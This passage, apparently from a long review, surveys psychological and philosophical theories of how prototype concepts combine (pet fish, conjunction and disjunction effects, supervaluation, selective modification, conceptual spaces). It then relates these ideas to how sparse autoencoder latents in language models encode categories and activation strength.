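These are shares of all responses, so they aren't comparable with Hampton's 25% and 54%, which cover only activities accepted in one category. The last row is an estimate of how much inconsistency comes from forgetting and changes of mind alone. The effect is only a little smaller with a yes-or-no question than with the rating scale. Overextension therefore occurs in judgments of membership, although ratings of typicality may inflate it.

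Chater and colleagues suggest that people become more lenient as the number of conditions grows. Someone casting a play might want a tall, blond man with a good memory and a convincing Scottish accent, but settle for a sandy-haired man of average height who meets the other requirements. In a fourth experiment, with 36 people, conjunctions of three categories, such as "a food, a plant, and a flavoring", produced more overextension than conjunctions of two. This explanation requires only that people have a flexible standard for membership, not that they form a new idea of what the combination is like.

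The goldfish pattern, in which the whole is rated higher than either part, was rare, making up 3% of the responses in the first experiment. Compensation between a good part and a poor part explains much more of the data on conjunctions than this pattern does, though the materials included few pairs with as little overlap as pets and fish.

### OR and NOT

Osherson and Smith tried to refute the maximum rule with the example of wealth, which they defined as having either capital assets or ready money. More of either makes a person wealthier, but the maximum rule counts only the larger. Hampton (1988), in *Disjunction of natural concepts*, considers this a poor example because wealth is a quantity, not a choice between two categories. He tested the rule on ordinary categories.

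Forty Stanford students judged whether 24 items belonged to each category in a pair, such as fruits and vegetables, and did this for eight pairs. A week later they judged whether the same items belonged to the disjunction, "fruits or vegetables". They excluded 5% of the items they had placed in both categories and 17% of those they had placed in only one, and they included 23% of those they had placed in neither. Hampton estimated that these rates would be 1%, 8% and 27% if people applied a strict OR but sometimes changed their minds. Changes of mind could therefore account for the overall rate of inclusions, but there were more exclusions than expected. The estimates assume that people would repeat an earlier judgment half the time, but no value of that probability explained all of the exclusions.

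Some exclusions seem to occur because one category in the phrase affects how people interpret the other. People accepted electric toothbrushes as household appliances, but many excluded them from "household appliances or kitchen utensils". The mention of kitchens may have narrowed what they counted as a household appliance.

Individual items can also be included far more often than changes of mind would allow. No participant considered a mushroom a fruit, and about half considered it a vegetable, yet nearly everyone accepted it as a "fruit or vegetable". The last two figures are 60% and 100% in Hampton's 2007 account and 50% and 90% in his 2017 account, an increase of 40 percentage points in both. If a mushroom's degree of membership is 0 for fruit and 0.6 for vegetable, both of Zadeh's rules for OR give 0.6. One participant explained a similar answer by saying "I feel it has to be in one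 category or the other".

Negation causes even larger departures. Hampton asked separate groups of people about desk lamps, and a majority accepted them in each of four categories: household appliances that are furniture, furniture that is a household appliance, household appliances that are not furniture, and furniture that is not a household appliance. The first two phrases describe the same set, so there are three sets, with no members in common. If everyone combined the categories strictly, each person would accept a desk lamp in at most one of these sets, and the shares accepting it should add up to no more than about 100%, however much people disagreed. With a majority for each set, the shares add up to more than 150%.

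### Every way of drawing the line

In *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995), the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee defend prototypes against Osherson and Smith. They argue that many of the problems come from fuzzy set theory, and that most of them disappear under a different treatment of vagueness.

Part of their reply is that the goldfish's 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 measure typicality, not membership, and no law of logic applies to typicality. *Note on the integration of prototype theory and fuzzy-set theory* similarly objects to equating the two. This answers the argument from guppies but not the argument from contradictions, because some items really are borderline members.

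Kamp and Partee use supervaluation for borderline cases. Suppose that men under 170 cm are clearly not tall, men over 180 cm clearly are, and those in between are borderline. Any cut-off between 170 and 180 cm is then a permissible way to make "tall" precise. A statement is true if it is true for every permissible cut-off, false if it is false for every one, and otherwise has no settled truth value. No cut-off makes a borderline man both tall and not tall, so "tall and not tall" is false of him. Every cut-off makes him one or the other, so "tall or not tall" is true of him, even though neither "tall" nor "not tall" is.

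Supervaluation can also give a statement a degree of truth, equal to the share of permissible cut-offs that make it true. If the permissible cut-offs for "tall" are spread evenly from 170 to 180 cm, John, at 172 cm, is tall to degree 0.2, and James, at 176 cm, is tall to degree 0.6.

| Statement | Minimum rule | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| John and James are both tall | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| James is tall and John is not | 0.6 | 0.4 |
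| John is tall and James is not | 0.2 | 0 |

The last line shows the benefit most clearly, because any cut-off that makes John tall also makes the taller man tall. Supervaluation is compositional, but the degree of the whole depends on which cut-offs make both parts true together, and that can't be calculated from the parts' separate degrees.

Hampton raises two difficulties for supervaluation. First, the region of borderline cases seems to need sharp edges of its own, at 170 and 180 cm in the example. Second, fruit can't be ordered on a scale comparable to height. People accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins and olives, and reproducing this with a share of cut-offs would require bringing back similarity to a prototype. Fodor and Lepore also argue that if it is puzzling how a sentence without a truth value can mean anything, supervaluation doesn't remove the puzzle.

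Hampton applies the same reasoning to his own shifting threshold. The threshold is fixed on any one occasion, so an item can't be both above and below it, and the contradiction is false every time. He admits that this doesn't account for people's ability to tell a borderline decision from a clear one while they are making it.

He also doubts that people always hear a contradiction in "chess is a sport and not a sport". They may think of tournament chess in one half and a casual game with a child in the other, or take "sport" broadly in one half and strictly in the other. Osherson and Smith dismissed such readings as loose talk. If they are right, the readings are not evidence against logic. But the desk lamp example suggests that category words also shift in meaning in phrases that nobody intends as a paradox.

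### Adjusting the modifier

Kamp and Partee do allow a meaning to shift in one way, by recalibrating the modifier to the noun. "Striped" has a different standard for apples than for zebras. In a simple version, one stretches the scale for the modifier so that it runs from 0 to 1 within the noun's category:

$$\mu_{A/N}(x) = \frac{\mu_A(x) - m}{M - m}$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest degrees of $A$ found among members of $N$. If plain apples are striped to degree 0 and the most striped apples only to degree 0.4, an apple at 0.4 gets a recalibrated degree of 1. It can then be a perfect striped apple without being a perfect apple or very striped. The goldfish example still requires the distinction between typicality and membership. Even if recalibration raises the goldfish's degree as a pet to 1, the minimum rule limits its degree as a pet fish to 0.8, its degree as a fish.

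Some of Hampton's results fit this account. Supervaluation by itself rules out overextension, because the cut-offs that make both parts true can't outnumber those that make either one true. Recalibration makes overextension possible. For example, chess has championships and governing bodies, so it may count as a sport by the standards of games even if it doesn't by the standards of sports in general. Recalibration also gives the two positions in a phrase different roles, which would explain why word order matters.

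This account doesn't explain why people accept items in the conjunction after rejecting them for the noun. If only the modifier shifts, every game which is a sport must still be a game, and people should overextend the head noun only about as often as they change their minds. But in the yes-or-no experiment by Chater and colleagues, people overextended the head noun 61 times and the qualifying noun 48 times, a difference too small to be significant. Hampton found the same problem in simpler phrases, where people accepted blackboards as school furniture after rejecting them as furniture.

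Dominance doesn't fit either, since "sport" outweighed "game" even when the two words changed places. The desk lamps don't fit because a desk lamp either meets the standard for furniture among household appliances or doesn't, whatever that standard is, so majorities shouldn't accept it both as an appliance that is furniture and as one that is not. Supervaluation can't account for the mushroom's rise from 60% to 100%, because at most 60% of the ways of drawing the category boundaries make it a fruit or a vegetable.

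*Prototypes and Compositionality* (2008) objects to recalibration on different grounds. If people happen to paint fire engines an odd shade of red, the typical red for a fire engine isn't a typical red. To recalibrate "red" correctly, one has to know how people paint fire engines, and neither the concept of red nor the concept of a fire engine supplies that fact. Whether this is a failure of composition depends on how much a concept contains. If knowing what fire engines look like is part of having the concept, the parts still determine the whole, but concepts must contain much more information. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, accept the need for outside information. In their weaker version of compositionality, the parts and the way they combine determine the content of a complex concept "together with general knowledge".

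## Combining prototypes

People may combine two prototypes and then compare an item with the result, rather than combining the item's scores in the two categories. Hampton and Jönsson call this the intensional route. They illustrate its advantage with Osherson and Smith's example of a shape halfway between a circle and a square. The shape may be as good a circle as a square, but it is a much better round square than a round circle. The scores alone can't explain this difference, because they are the same for both phrases. Someone who knows what squares are like can imagine a rounded one, and the shape fits that description well.

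This doesn't explain where the prototype of "round square" comes from, and people understand many phrases whose examples they have never seen.

### Moving the votes

*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) proposed the selective modification model, which describes how to build a prototype for a phrase made of an adjective and a noun. Each attribute in a prototype, such as colour or shape, has a weight and a number of votes spread over its possible values. The weight reflects how well the attribute separates the category from rival categories. A value has more votes if it is common in the category or easy to notice.

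An adjective selects one attribute of the noun, moves all of that attribute's votes to the value the adjective names, and increases the attribute's weight. In "red apple", colour gets more weight because it is the only attribute that distinguishes red apples from green ones, whereas it is one of many that distinguish apples from oranges.

| Attribute | Apple | Red apple |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 25 red, 5 green (weight 1) | 30 red (weight 2) |
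| Shape | 15 round, 5 cylindrical (weight 0.5) | unchanged |
| Texture | 25 smooth, 5 rough (weight 0.25) | unchanged |

To score an item, one compares its votes with those of the prototype, attribute by attribute:

$$\text{typicality} = \sum_i w_i\,(\text{shared}_i - \text{prototype only}_i - \text{item only}_i)$$

Suppose a particular apple has 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth. Compared with "apple", it shares 25 votes for red, lacks the prototype's 5 for green, and has 5 extra for red, so colour contributes 15. Shape adds 2.5 and texture 3.75, for a total of about 21. Compared with "red apple", colour contributes 2 × 30 = 60 and the total is about 66. A brown apple of the same shape and texture has these scores:

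| Item | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

The red apple is therefore a better example of a red apple than of an apple, which contradicts the minimum rule. The model also predicts a larger improvement for unlikely adjectives (120 points for the brown apple, 45 for the red one). Earlier experiments by Smith and Osherson found this pattern.

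The votes and weights above are illustrative, but Smith and colleagues also estimated them from data. They asked 60 students to list properties of fruits or vegetables, and counted each student who mentioned a property as one vote for it. They then predicted how 30 other students would rate 15 fruits and 15 vegetables as examples of phrases like "red fruit" and "long vegetable". The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70 across all ten categories, and 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases. The predictions failed for "white fruit" and "long fruit", partly because hardly any fruit on the list was white or long. The researchers chose the size of the weight increase, along with three other numbers, to maximize the correlations. The best increase was about fourfold for fruits and eightfold for vegetables.

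Within its limits the model is compositional, since the adjective and the noun's prototype determine the result. The adjective multiplies a weight, so the combination isn't additive. Nor is it a logical AND, because the two words have different roles. The model can also be applied repeatedly. "Very" multiplies the votes for red in "very red fruit", while "slightly" reduces them. The model's predictions were least accurate for "very slightly".

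### Adjectives that change several attributes

Moving votes within only one attribute is too simple even for apples. Brown apples are usually more shrivelled and less sweet than red ones, so "brown" should also change texture and taste. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found a similar effect with spoons. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they judged large ones more typical, so specifying the material changed which size was typical.

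Smith and colleagues reply that people have seen many wooden spoons and may simply remember that they are large. If so, the example doesn't contradict their account of how people build new prototypes. But a fair test would then need unfamiliar phrases, and they admit that some of their own phrases were familiar too.

Other modifiers raise different problems. "Shrivelled" affects both shape and texture, which the model could handle by moving two sets of votes. "Upside-down fruit" specifies orientation, which the fruit prototype probably doesn't include. A fake apple has roughly the colour and shape of a real one, but its origin and taste differ, and it isn't an apple. To understand "apartment dog", a person has to work out that "apartment" refers to where the dog lives, then infer that such a dog is probably small and quiet. The model has no step that produces this inference.

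Even the halfway shape is a problem for the basic recipe. Suppose it has 15 votes for round and 15 for square, while blocks have 30 for square and balls 30 for round. Adding "round" moves all the votes for blocks to round, so "round block" and "round ball" have the same shape votes, and the halfway shape scores the same on both. Smith and colleagues suggest leaving some votes on square. If "round block" has 20 votes for round and 10 for square, the halfway shape shares 25 of them and scores 25 − 5 − 5 = 15 before weighting, against 15 − 15 − 15 = −15 for "round ball". This revision makes a new prediction, which they had not tested, that the most typical round block is not perfectly round.

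### Inheriting, dropping and adding attributes

Hampton's composite prototype model treats the two categories more equally and says explicitly where outside knowledge comes in. He developed it for phrases such as "sports which are games". Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe six steps:

1. Pool the attributes of both prototypes.
2. Keep any attribute that is necessary for either category, such as gills for fish.
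3. Give every other attribute the average of its two weights, counting zero where a prototype lacks it.
4. Drop attributes whose weight is now low.
5. Use general knowledge to check that the rest fit together, removing or adding attributes where needed.
6. Add attributes of any examples that come to mind.

Here is how this might go for "pet fish", with invented weights and a cut-off of 2.

| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Average | Result for "pet fish" |
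|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0 | necessary | – | kept |
| Lives in someone's home | 8 | 0 | 4 | kept |
| Lives in water | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | kept |
| People stroke it | 6 | 0 | 3 | removed, because it doesn't fit with living in water |
| People eat it | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | dropped |
| Brightly coloured | 0 | 0 | 0 | added from memory |

A goldfish now matches the combined prototype better than it matches "pet" or "fish", because the attributes that counted against it have gone.

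Averaging also explains the overextension that Hampton found. In an example from Hampton and Jönsson, an item belongs to category A if it has any two of three attributes, to B if it has any two of three others, and to "A and B" if it has any four of the six. An item with all three A attributes and one B attribute then belongs to "A and B" without belonging to B. But the same procedure gives a strict AND if, in each category, one attribute is enough for membership and the others together are not.

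"Brightly coloured" is an emergent attribute, one that people give to a combination but not to either part. Emergent attributes can come from step 5 or step 6, and the difference matters for composition. People can work out that boiled celery is soft from what they know about boiling and vegetables. To know that pet fish are orange, they have to have seen some or heard about them, because they can't infer the colour from general knowledge of pets and fish.

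If people start with the noun's attributes and adjust them afterwards, emergent attributes should take longer to become available. Springer and Murphy (1992) found the opposite. People were faster to confirm that boiled celery is soft, an emergent attribute, than that it is green, an attribute of celery itself. But their participants answered in their own time, and "boiled celery is green" is an odd thing to say, because boiling has nothing to do with the colour. Jönsson and Hampton point to a later experiment by McElree, Murphy and Ochoa (2006), which made people respond quickly. The noun's attributes were then available significantly earlier than emergent ones, as the order of steps in the composite model would suggest.

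### Solitary penguins and uncomfortable sofas

Both models rely on inheritance, at least as a starting point. A person who knows that sofas have backrests should still expect one on an uncomfortable sofa. Similarly, Bolik and colleagues expect the shovel latents to carry over to "yellow shovel".

Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) challenged this assumption in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*. Different groups of people rated how likely statements were to be true, with and without modifiers. People rated "Penguins live in cold climates" higher than "Solitary penguins live in cold climates". Ratings fell even when the modifier was true of all penguins, as in "flightless penguins". Connolly and colleagues concluded that people don't carry a noun's typical properties over to the phrase. On their account, a complex concept contains its parts unchanged, and people use general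 knowledge afterwards to guess what such things are like.

Jönsson and Hampton instead showed people both sentences and asked which was more likely to be true, or whether they were equally likely.

| Modifier | Judged equally likely |
|---|---|
| One typical ("flightless") | 69% |
| One atypical ("solitary") | 61% |
| Two atypical ("solitary migrant") | 60% |

When people did prefer the unmodified sentence, they mostly explained that it was the more sensible thing to say or gave a factual reason, such as that unripe peaches are less juicy. Jönsson and Hampton estimate that the modifier lowered people's judgments without any such reason in fewer than one comparison in ten. The method may overstate inheritance, though, because seeing the two sentences together makes it obvious that only the modifier differs, which could encourage people to answer "equally likely".

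They also found that properties people considered more likely for the plain noun tended to be considered more likely for the modified noun. The correlations were 0.41 with one atypical modifier and 0.45 with two. The noun's properties therefore carry over to some extent, but judgments about the plain noun explain only about a fifth of the variation in judgments about the modified noun.

Jönsson and Hampton deny that prototype models predict full inheritance. In the composite model, an attribute that belongs only to the noun loses half its weight unless it is necessary. In the selective modification model, extra weight on colour leaves a smaller share for everything else. In the example above, shape has 0.5 of a total weight of 1.75 (29%) for "apple" and 0.5 of 2.75 (18%) for "red apple". This defence is less convincing for selective modification, because the votes for "round" don't change,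 and participants were judging how likely apples are to be round, which is closer to votes than to weights. Neither model includes a rule for converting its numbers into a rating of likelihood, so the experiments can't clearly refute either.

It can also be reasonable to rate the modified statement lower. If nothing else is known about solitary penguins, the best guess is that they resemble penguins in general, but a small subgroup is more likely to be unusual. Jönsson and Hampton offer this as a defence of inheritance, although they doubt people reason this way.

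The defence doesn't work for statements about *all* members of a category. If all sofas have backrests, then all uncomfortable handmade sofas do too. In *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, Jönsson and Hampton (2006) gave 21 students general statements, like the one about all sofas, and modified ones, like the one about uncomfortable handmade sofas. Each student saw only one version of each statement. The students accepted 72% of the general statements and 51% of the modified ones. In a second experiment, each student judged both versions, on average 18 sentences apart. Students rejected the modified version in 56 of the 210 cases (27%) where they had accepted the general one.

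Some of this is carelessness, because students also made the opposite pair of judgments, accepting the modified version and rejecting the general one. But this happened in only 8% of all pairs, against 20% for the fallacy. The effect persisted when 69 other students judged the statements worded with "all", "all ... always", "every single" or "100% of". They accepted 72% of the general statements and 60% of the modified ones, with no reliable difference between the wordings.

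When asked directly, students agreed with 90% of statements such as "an uncomfortable handmade sofa is a sofa", and leaving out the doubtful ones made no difference to the errors. So people believe that the smaller category lies inside the larger one, but often don't use this belief when they judge what is true of each. Jönsson and Hampton think people judge instead by how strongly the property belongs to the combined prototype. People may have the logical structure and neglect it, as a defender of classical combination could argue, but this doesn't explain why their errors favour the general statement.

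### The pet fish argument

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996) that concepts can't be prototypes, whatever these experiments find. People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts with a limited stock of concepts, an ability known as productivity. Fodor and Lepore reason that concepts must therefore be compositional, and that prototypes are not. They draw the same conclusion from a related ability, systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as expected if both thoughts are made of the same parts.

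The standard evidence that prototypes don't compose is that a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Fodor and Lepore wrote partly in reply to Kamp and Partee, who had suggested that prototypes fail to compose only in rather exotic cases. Other examples do show this effect, but Hampton and Jönsson report that the original example, the guppy, did not when researchers tested it.

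Fodor separately argued in 1981 that many complex concepts have no prototype. Nothing is a typical example of "not a cat", since the category includes bicycles, Tuesdays and the number seven. Yet people understand the concept and can use it to build further thoughts.

Jönsson and Hampton reply that productivity doesn't require strict composition, only a set of rules that can apply to their own results. The composite model can combine games with hobbies, then combine the result with dangerous activities, and so on without limit. It is also systematic, because anyone who can form "sports that are games" can form "games that are sports". The rules may draw on general knowledge at each step and still always produce a result.

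This shows that a limited mind could produce unlimited prototypes without strict composition, but not that two people would produce the same ones. If what people know about aquariums helps form their concept of a pet fish, then people with different knowledge have different concepts, even if they agree completely about pets and about fish. Fodor and Lepore want composition partly because it would guarantee shared meaning. Defenders of prototypes can claim only that people's concepts are similar enough for them to understand one another, though people may not share more than that.

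Another reply is that productivity requires only that people *can* build a phrase's prototype from its parts when they have nothing else to go on, not that they usually do. Someone who has never seen or heard of a pet fish might imagine a small grey fish in a tank, and would still have understood the phrase. Someone who has kept goldfish remembers them instead. On this view, the pet fish example is about memory and reveals little about how people understand new phrases. The reply works well for the bright colours of pet fish but less well for "apartment dog", where even someone new to the phrase has to reason about noise and space. As with the colour of fire engines, that reasoning counts as composition only if the concepts themselves contain the knowledge it uses.

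Neither reply addresses "not a cat". Smith and colleagues respond to that argument by limiting their model to complex concepts that have prototypes, and by saying that a prototype is only part of a concept. The concept's core would then determine what counts as a cat, and "not" would apply to the core. This is reasonable, but it means accepting Fodor and Lepore's conclusion that concepts are not simply prototypes.

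The pet fish argument therefore refutes the view that concepts are only prototypes, if composition has to use the prototypes alone. It doesn't rule out a role for prototypes when people combine concepts, and the votes for apples and vegetables are good evidence that they have one.

### Categories as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors published a geometric version of prototype theory in a 2000 book. In his conceptual spaces, each dimension is a quality by which people compare things, such as hue, size or sweetness. An object is a point, and a category is a region. He proposes that natural categories are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them.

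Prototypes lead to convex regions if each object belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, a point $x$ is at least as close to prototype $p$ as to a rival $q$ when

$$\|x-p\|^2 \le \|x-q\|^2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 2(q-p)\cdot x \le \|q\|^2-\|p\|^2$$

The $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the object's coordinates to compare with a cut-off. Each rival therefore adds one flat boundary, and the region inside all the boundaries is convex. As in Hampton's threshold account, membership can be yes or no while typicality is graded, here by distance from $p$.

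The simplest way to combine two categories is to take the overlap of their regions. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so its centre can serve as a prototype. Suppose that, on some dimension, pets range from 0 to 10 and fish from 8 to 20, with prototypes at 5 and 14. Pet fish then range from 8 to 10, with a prototype at 9, which is near the edge of both categories. Prototypes can be combined this way, but only if the boundaries are also known. If pets ranged from 1 to 9 and fish from 7 to 21, their prototypes would still be at 5 and 14, but the prototype of a pet fish would be at 8. The geometry explains why a typical pet fish can be an atypical pet. It doesn't explain why a typical pet fish is orange, unless the only things in both categories are orange.

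This geometry also helps explain why "not a cat" lacks a prototype. If cats occupy a small region, everything else surrounds it, and two things on opposite sides have cats between them. The non-cat region therefore isn't convex, and its centre may even fall among the cats. The region is still well defined, because it contains everything that isn't a cat.

Overlap fails for phrases like "blue apple". Apples range from green through yellow to red, so the apple region doesn't overlap with blue, yet people still know what to imagine. Here the modifier's region replaces the noun's region on the relevant dimensions and leaves the other dimensions unchanged, much as "brown" moved all the colour votes for apples. Unlike overlap, replacement depends on which word is the modifier. Some modifiers must first be recalibrated to the noun, as "white" is in "white wine". Like selective modification, replacement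 ignores correlations between dimensions. Changing a spoon's material to wood should also change its size, but replacement changes only the material.

Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, considers spaces too restrictive a model of similarity, and his earlier findings give a reason for this view. As Jönsson and Hampton recount, people agreed that a car headlight is a kind of lamp and that a lamp is a kind of furniture, but denied that a headlight is furniture. Fixed regions in a space cannot produce these judgments, because if the region for lamps contains headlights and the region for furniture contains lamps, the region for furniture must also contain headlights. A spatial model can allow for the judgments if "lamp" covers a different region in each question, but then predicting a combination would require first knowing how each word's region changes when it is paired with the other word.

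## What a feature's activation strength measures

A latent in a sparse autoencoder also gives each input a score. Suppose a latent labelled "yellow" has an activation of 4 on one word and 2 on another. If the latent works as a switch, the difference means nothing, because both words count as yellow. If the activation is a degree of membership, the second word describes something that is only partly yellow. The activation could also measure a quantity, such as how much yellow there is. The encoder's formula is consistent with all three interpretations, but it limits what kind of similarity a latent can measure.

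### Templates and prototypes

Before the offset and the cut-off are applied, a latent's score is the dot product of the activation vector with a learned template. Suppose the template is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The table compares the dot product with a similarity score that decreases with distance $d$ from the template, as in the exemplar formula.

| Point | Dot product | Similarity $e^{-d}$ |
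|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0.47 |

The point (1.2, 1.6) is an exaggerated version of the template. It has the highest dot product in the table but the lowest similarity, because the dot product keeps growing as a point moves further in the template's direction, while similarity to a prototype is highest at the prototype itself. The last row shows that a point can also match the template's dot product without being near the template.

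Hampton's weighted sum is a dot product too, but it has a ceiling because each attribute is either present or absent. Nothing can outscore a robin that has every attribute on the list. Activation vectors have no such ceiling, unless they all have about the same length. For a template $p$ of length one,

$$\|x-p\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 1 - 2\,p\cdot x$$

so if $\|x\|$ is fixed, the point with the larger dot product is always the closer one. Whether a latent behaves like a direction or like a prototype therefore depends partly on where the network's activation vectors lie.

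### Where the cut-off falls

Whether a latent counts as active depends on the SAE's design. In a standard ReLU design, the cut-off is zero, after the offset. A JumpReLU design learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes on anything above it unchanged. A TopK design keeps only the $k$ highest activations on each token, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives 32, 64 and 128 as typical values of $k$. Gated SAEs use one calculation to choose the active latents and another to estimate their strength, much as some psychologists separate category membership from typicality.

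In a TopK design, whether a latent is active depends on how its score ranks against those of the other latents. If $k$ is 32, a "yellow" latent that ranks 33rd on a complicated sentence is set to zero, although the same score might rank tenth on a simpler one. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the thing isn't yellow.

### Labels fit strong activations best

Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their training data but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the background rate, so weak activations are still evidence of Arabic script, although most of them occur on other tokens.

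Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, specifies which characters are in Arabic script. Membership is therefore as clear-cut as it is for odd numbers, and here too the graded scores don't show that it comes in degrees.

A latent can also seem to fit its category poorly at low activations because the test is flawed. Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA sequences with an automatic check for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. Many examples with weaker activations failed the check, but the check missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps.

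Later work found the same decline in other models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Adly Templeton and colleagues that the weakest activations are the hardest to interpret. The paper confirmed this with a test that needs no labels, in which a judge picks out the one text that doesn't belong. People averaged 65% accuracy over 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The decline isn't universal; for the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even with examples from the lower part of the activation range.

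How researchers produce labels probably adds to the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. A language model reads 15 passages and writes a short description of what activates the latent. Ten of the passages contain the latent's strongest activations, and the procedure favours strong activations when it picks the other five. This biases the label towards the best examples, and Rosch and Mervis suspected that people's beliefs about categories have the same bias. Other researchers sample passages evenly from ten bands of activation strength, so the labelling model can take weak cases into account.

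### Texts that a latent misses

A latent's specificity is the share of its activations that fit its label. Its sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the label that activate it. A "harmful request" latent could have perfect specificity and still fail to activate on most harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They tested 2,061 of the about one million latents in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well. But of the 1,347 latents whose labels were very accurate by the usual automatic measure, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

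The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples that did activate it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

Sometimes a latent misses a case because another latent fires instead. The Arabic latent did not fire on a prefix that means "the", but a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. In such cases the SAE does represent the property, but someone who watches only one latent will miss it. Misses in general are more common in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often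 failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the largest SAEs.

An inactive latent is weak evidence that a property is absent. Tian and colleagues checked only whether a latent fired, so their results don't show whether the passages it missed fell just below the cut-off, as borderline cases would, or far below it.

### Forcing latents to be on or off

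Many researchers treat latents as either on or off. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses latents to find patterns in collections of text, ignores activation strength by default because it is "not a well-understood" property. Ignoring it would lose no information if latents were only ever on or off.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by training versions of SAEs in which every activation is either 0 or 1. They mostly used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. One of their ordinary, graded latents shows why they tried this. It fires inside the documentation text of Python programs in the top 70% of its activation range, but in the bottom 30% it also fires in many contexts unrelated to code.

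Binary latents were easier to interpret on average, but replacing the real layer with them made the language model's predictions worse. So activation strength carries information that the network uses, although some of the decline could come from binary codes being harder to train. The on-off pattern was often enough to detect whether a text contained a concept. After fine-tuning, binary codes did better than graded ones at three of the four layers tested.

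Forcing latents to be binary also produced some that fire very often. The most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, whereas no graded latent fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fire, binary latents lost their advantage in interpretability and often scored worse than graded ones. They suspect that the uninterpretable information had moved from weak activations into these very frequent latents, and that no method can remove it completely. But this pattern comes from a model with 135 million parameters. In a single run on a version with 1.7 billion, binary latents scored higher even after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one test, 0.70 against 0.67 on another).

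Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds, because some concepts suit a continuous value and others a yes or no. Ordinary SAEs show some sign of this. *ContextBench* (2025), a test set of 205 latents, includes some whose activations cluster around two values, and notes that earlier work had described such latents as particularly high quality. A latent with few activations between the two clusters is nearly an on/off switch, whatever its numerical scale.

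### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties take two or more numbers to represent, so the activation of a single latent can't fully capture them. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle.

The weekday circle has two coordinates, but it counts as one feature under the definition Engels and colleagues use. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they vary independently, and dog breeds can be split because a dog has only one of them. The weekday circle's coordinates aren't independent, since knowing one narrows the other down to at most two values,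 and they do occur together, since most days need both.

This revises the linear representation hypothesis without abandoning it. Activations are still sums, but each term can be a point in a small space of its own:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, and the matrix $V_i$ maps it into the larger space. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that these models use them to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

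An SAE tends to represent such a circle with many latents that point at different parts of it. Two directions could describe the circle, but both would have to be active for most days, and training penalises simultaneous activity.

Suppose a latent's direction points exactly at Monday, and the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. If all the vectors have length one, the dot product of the latent's direction with each day is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days. With a cut-off at zero, the latent is 62% as active on Tuesday as on Monday. This overlap comes from fitting seven days into two dimensions and doesn't mean that Tuesday is partly a Monday. A cut-off of 0.7 would make the latent inactive on Tuesday and Sunday.

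### Seven states or a continuous ring

A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent, for example, midnight or doubt about which day it is. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning a time early in the day shifts the representation towards the previous day, and mentioning a late time shifts it towards the next. They concluded that the circle represents time continuously.

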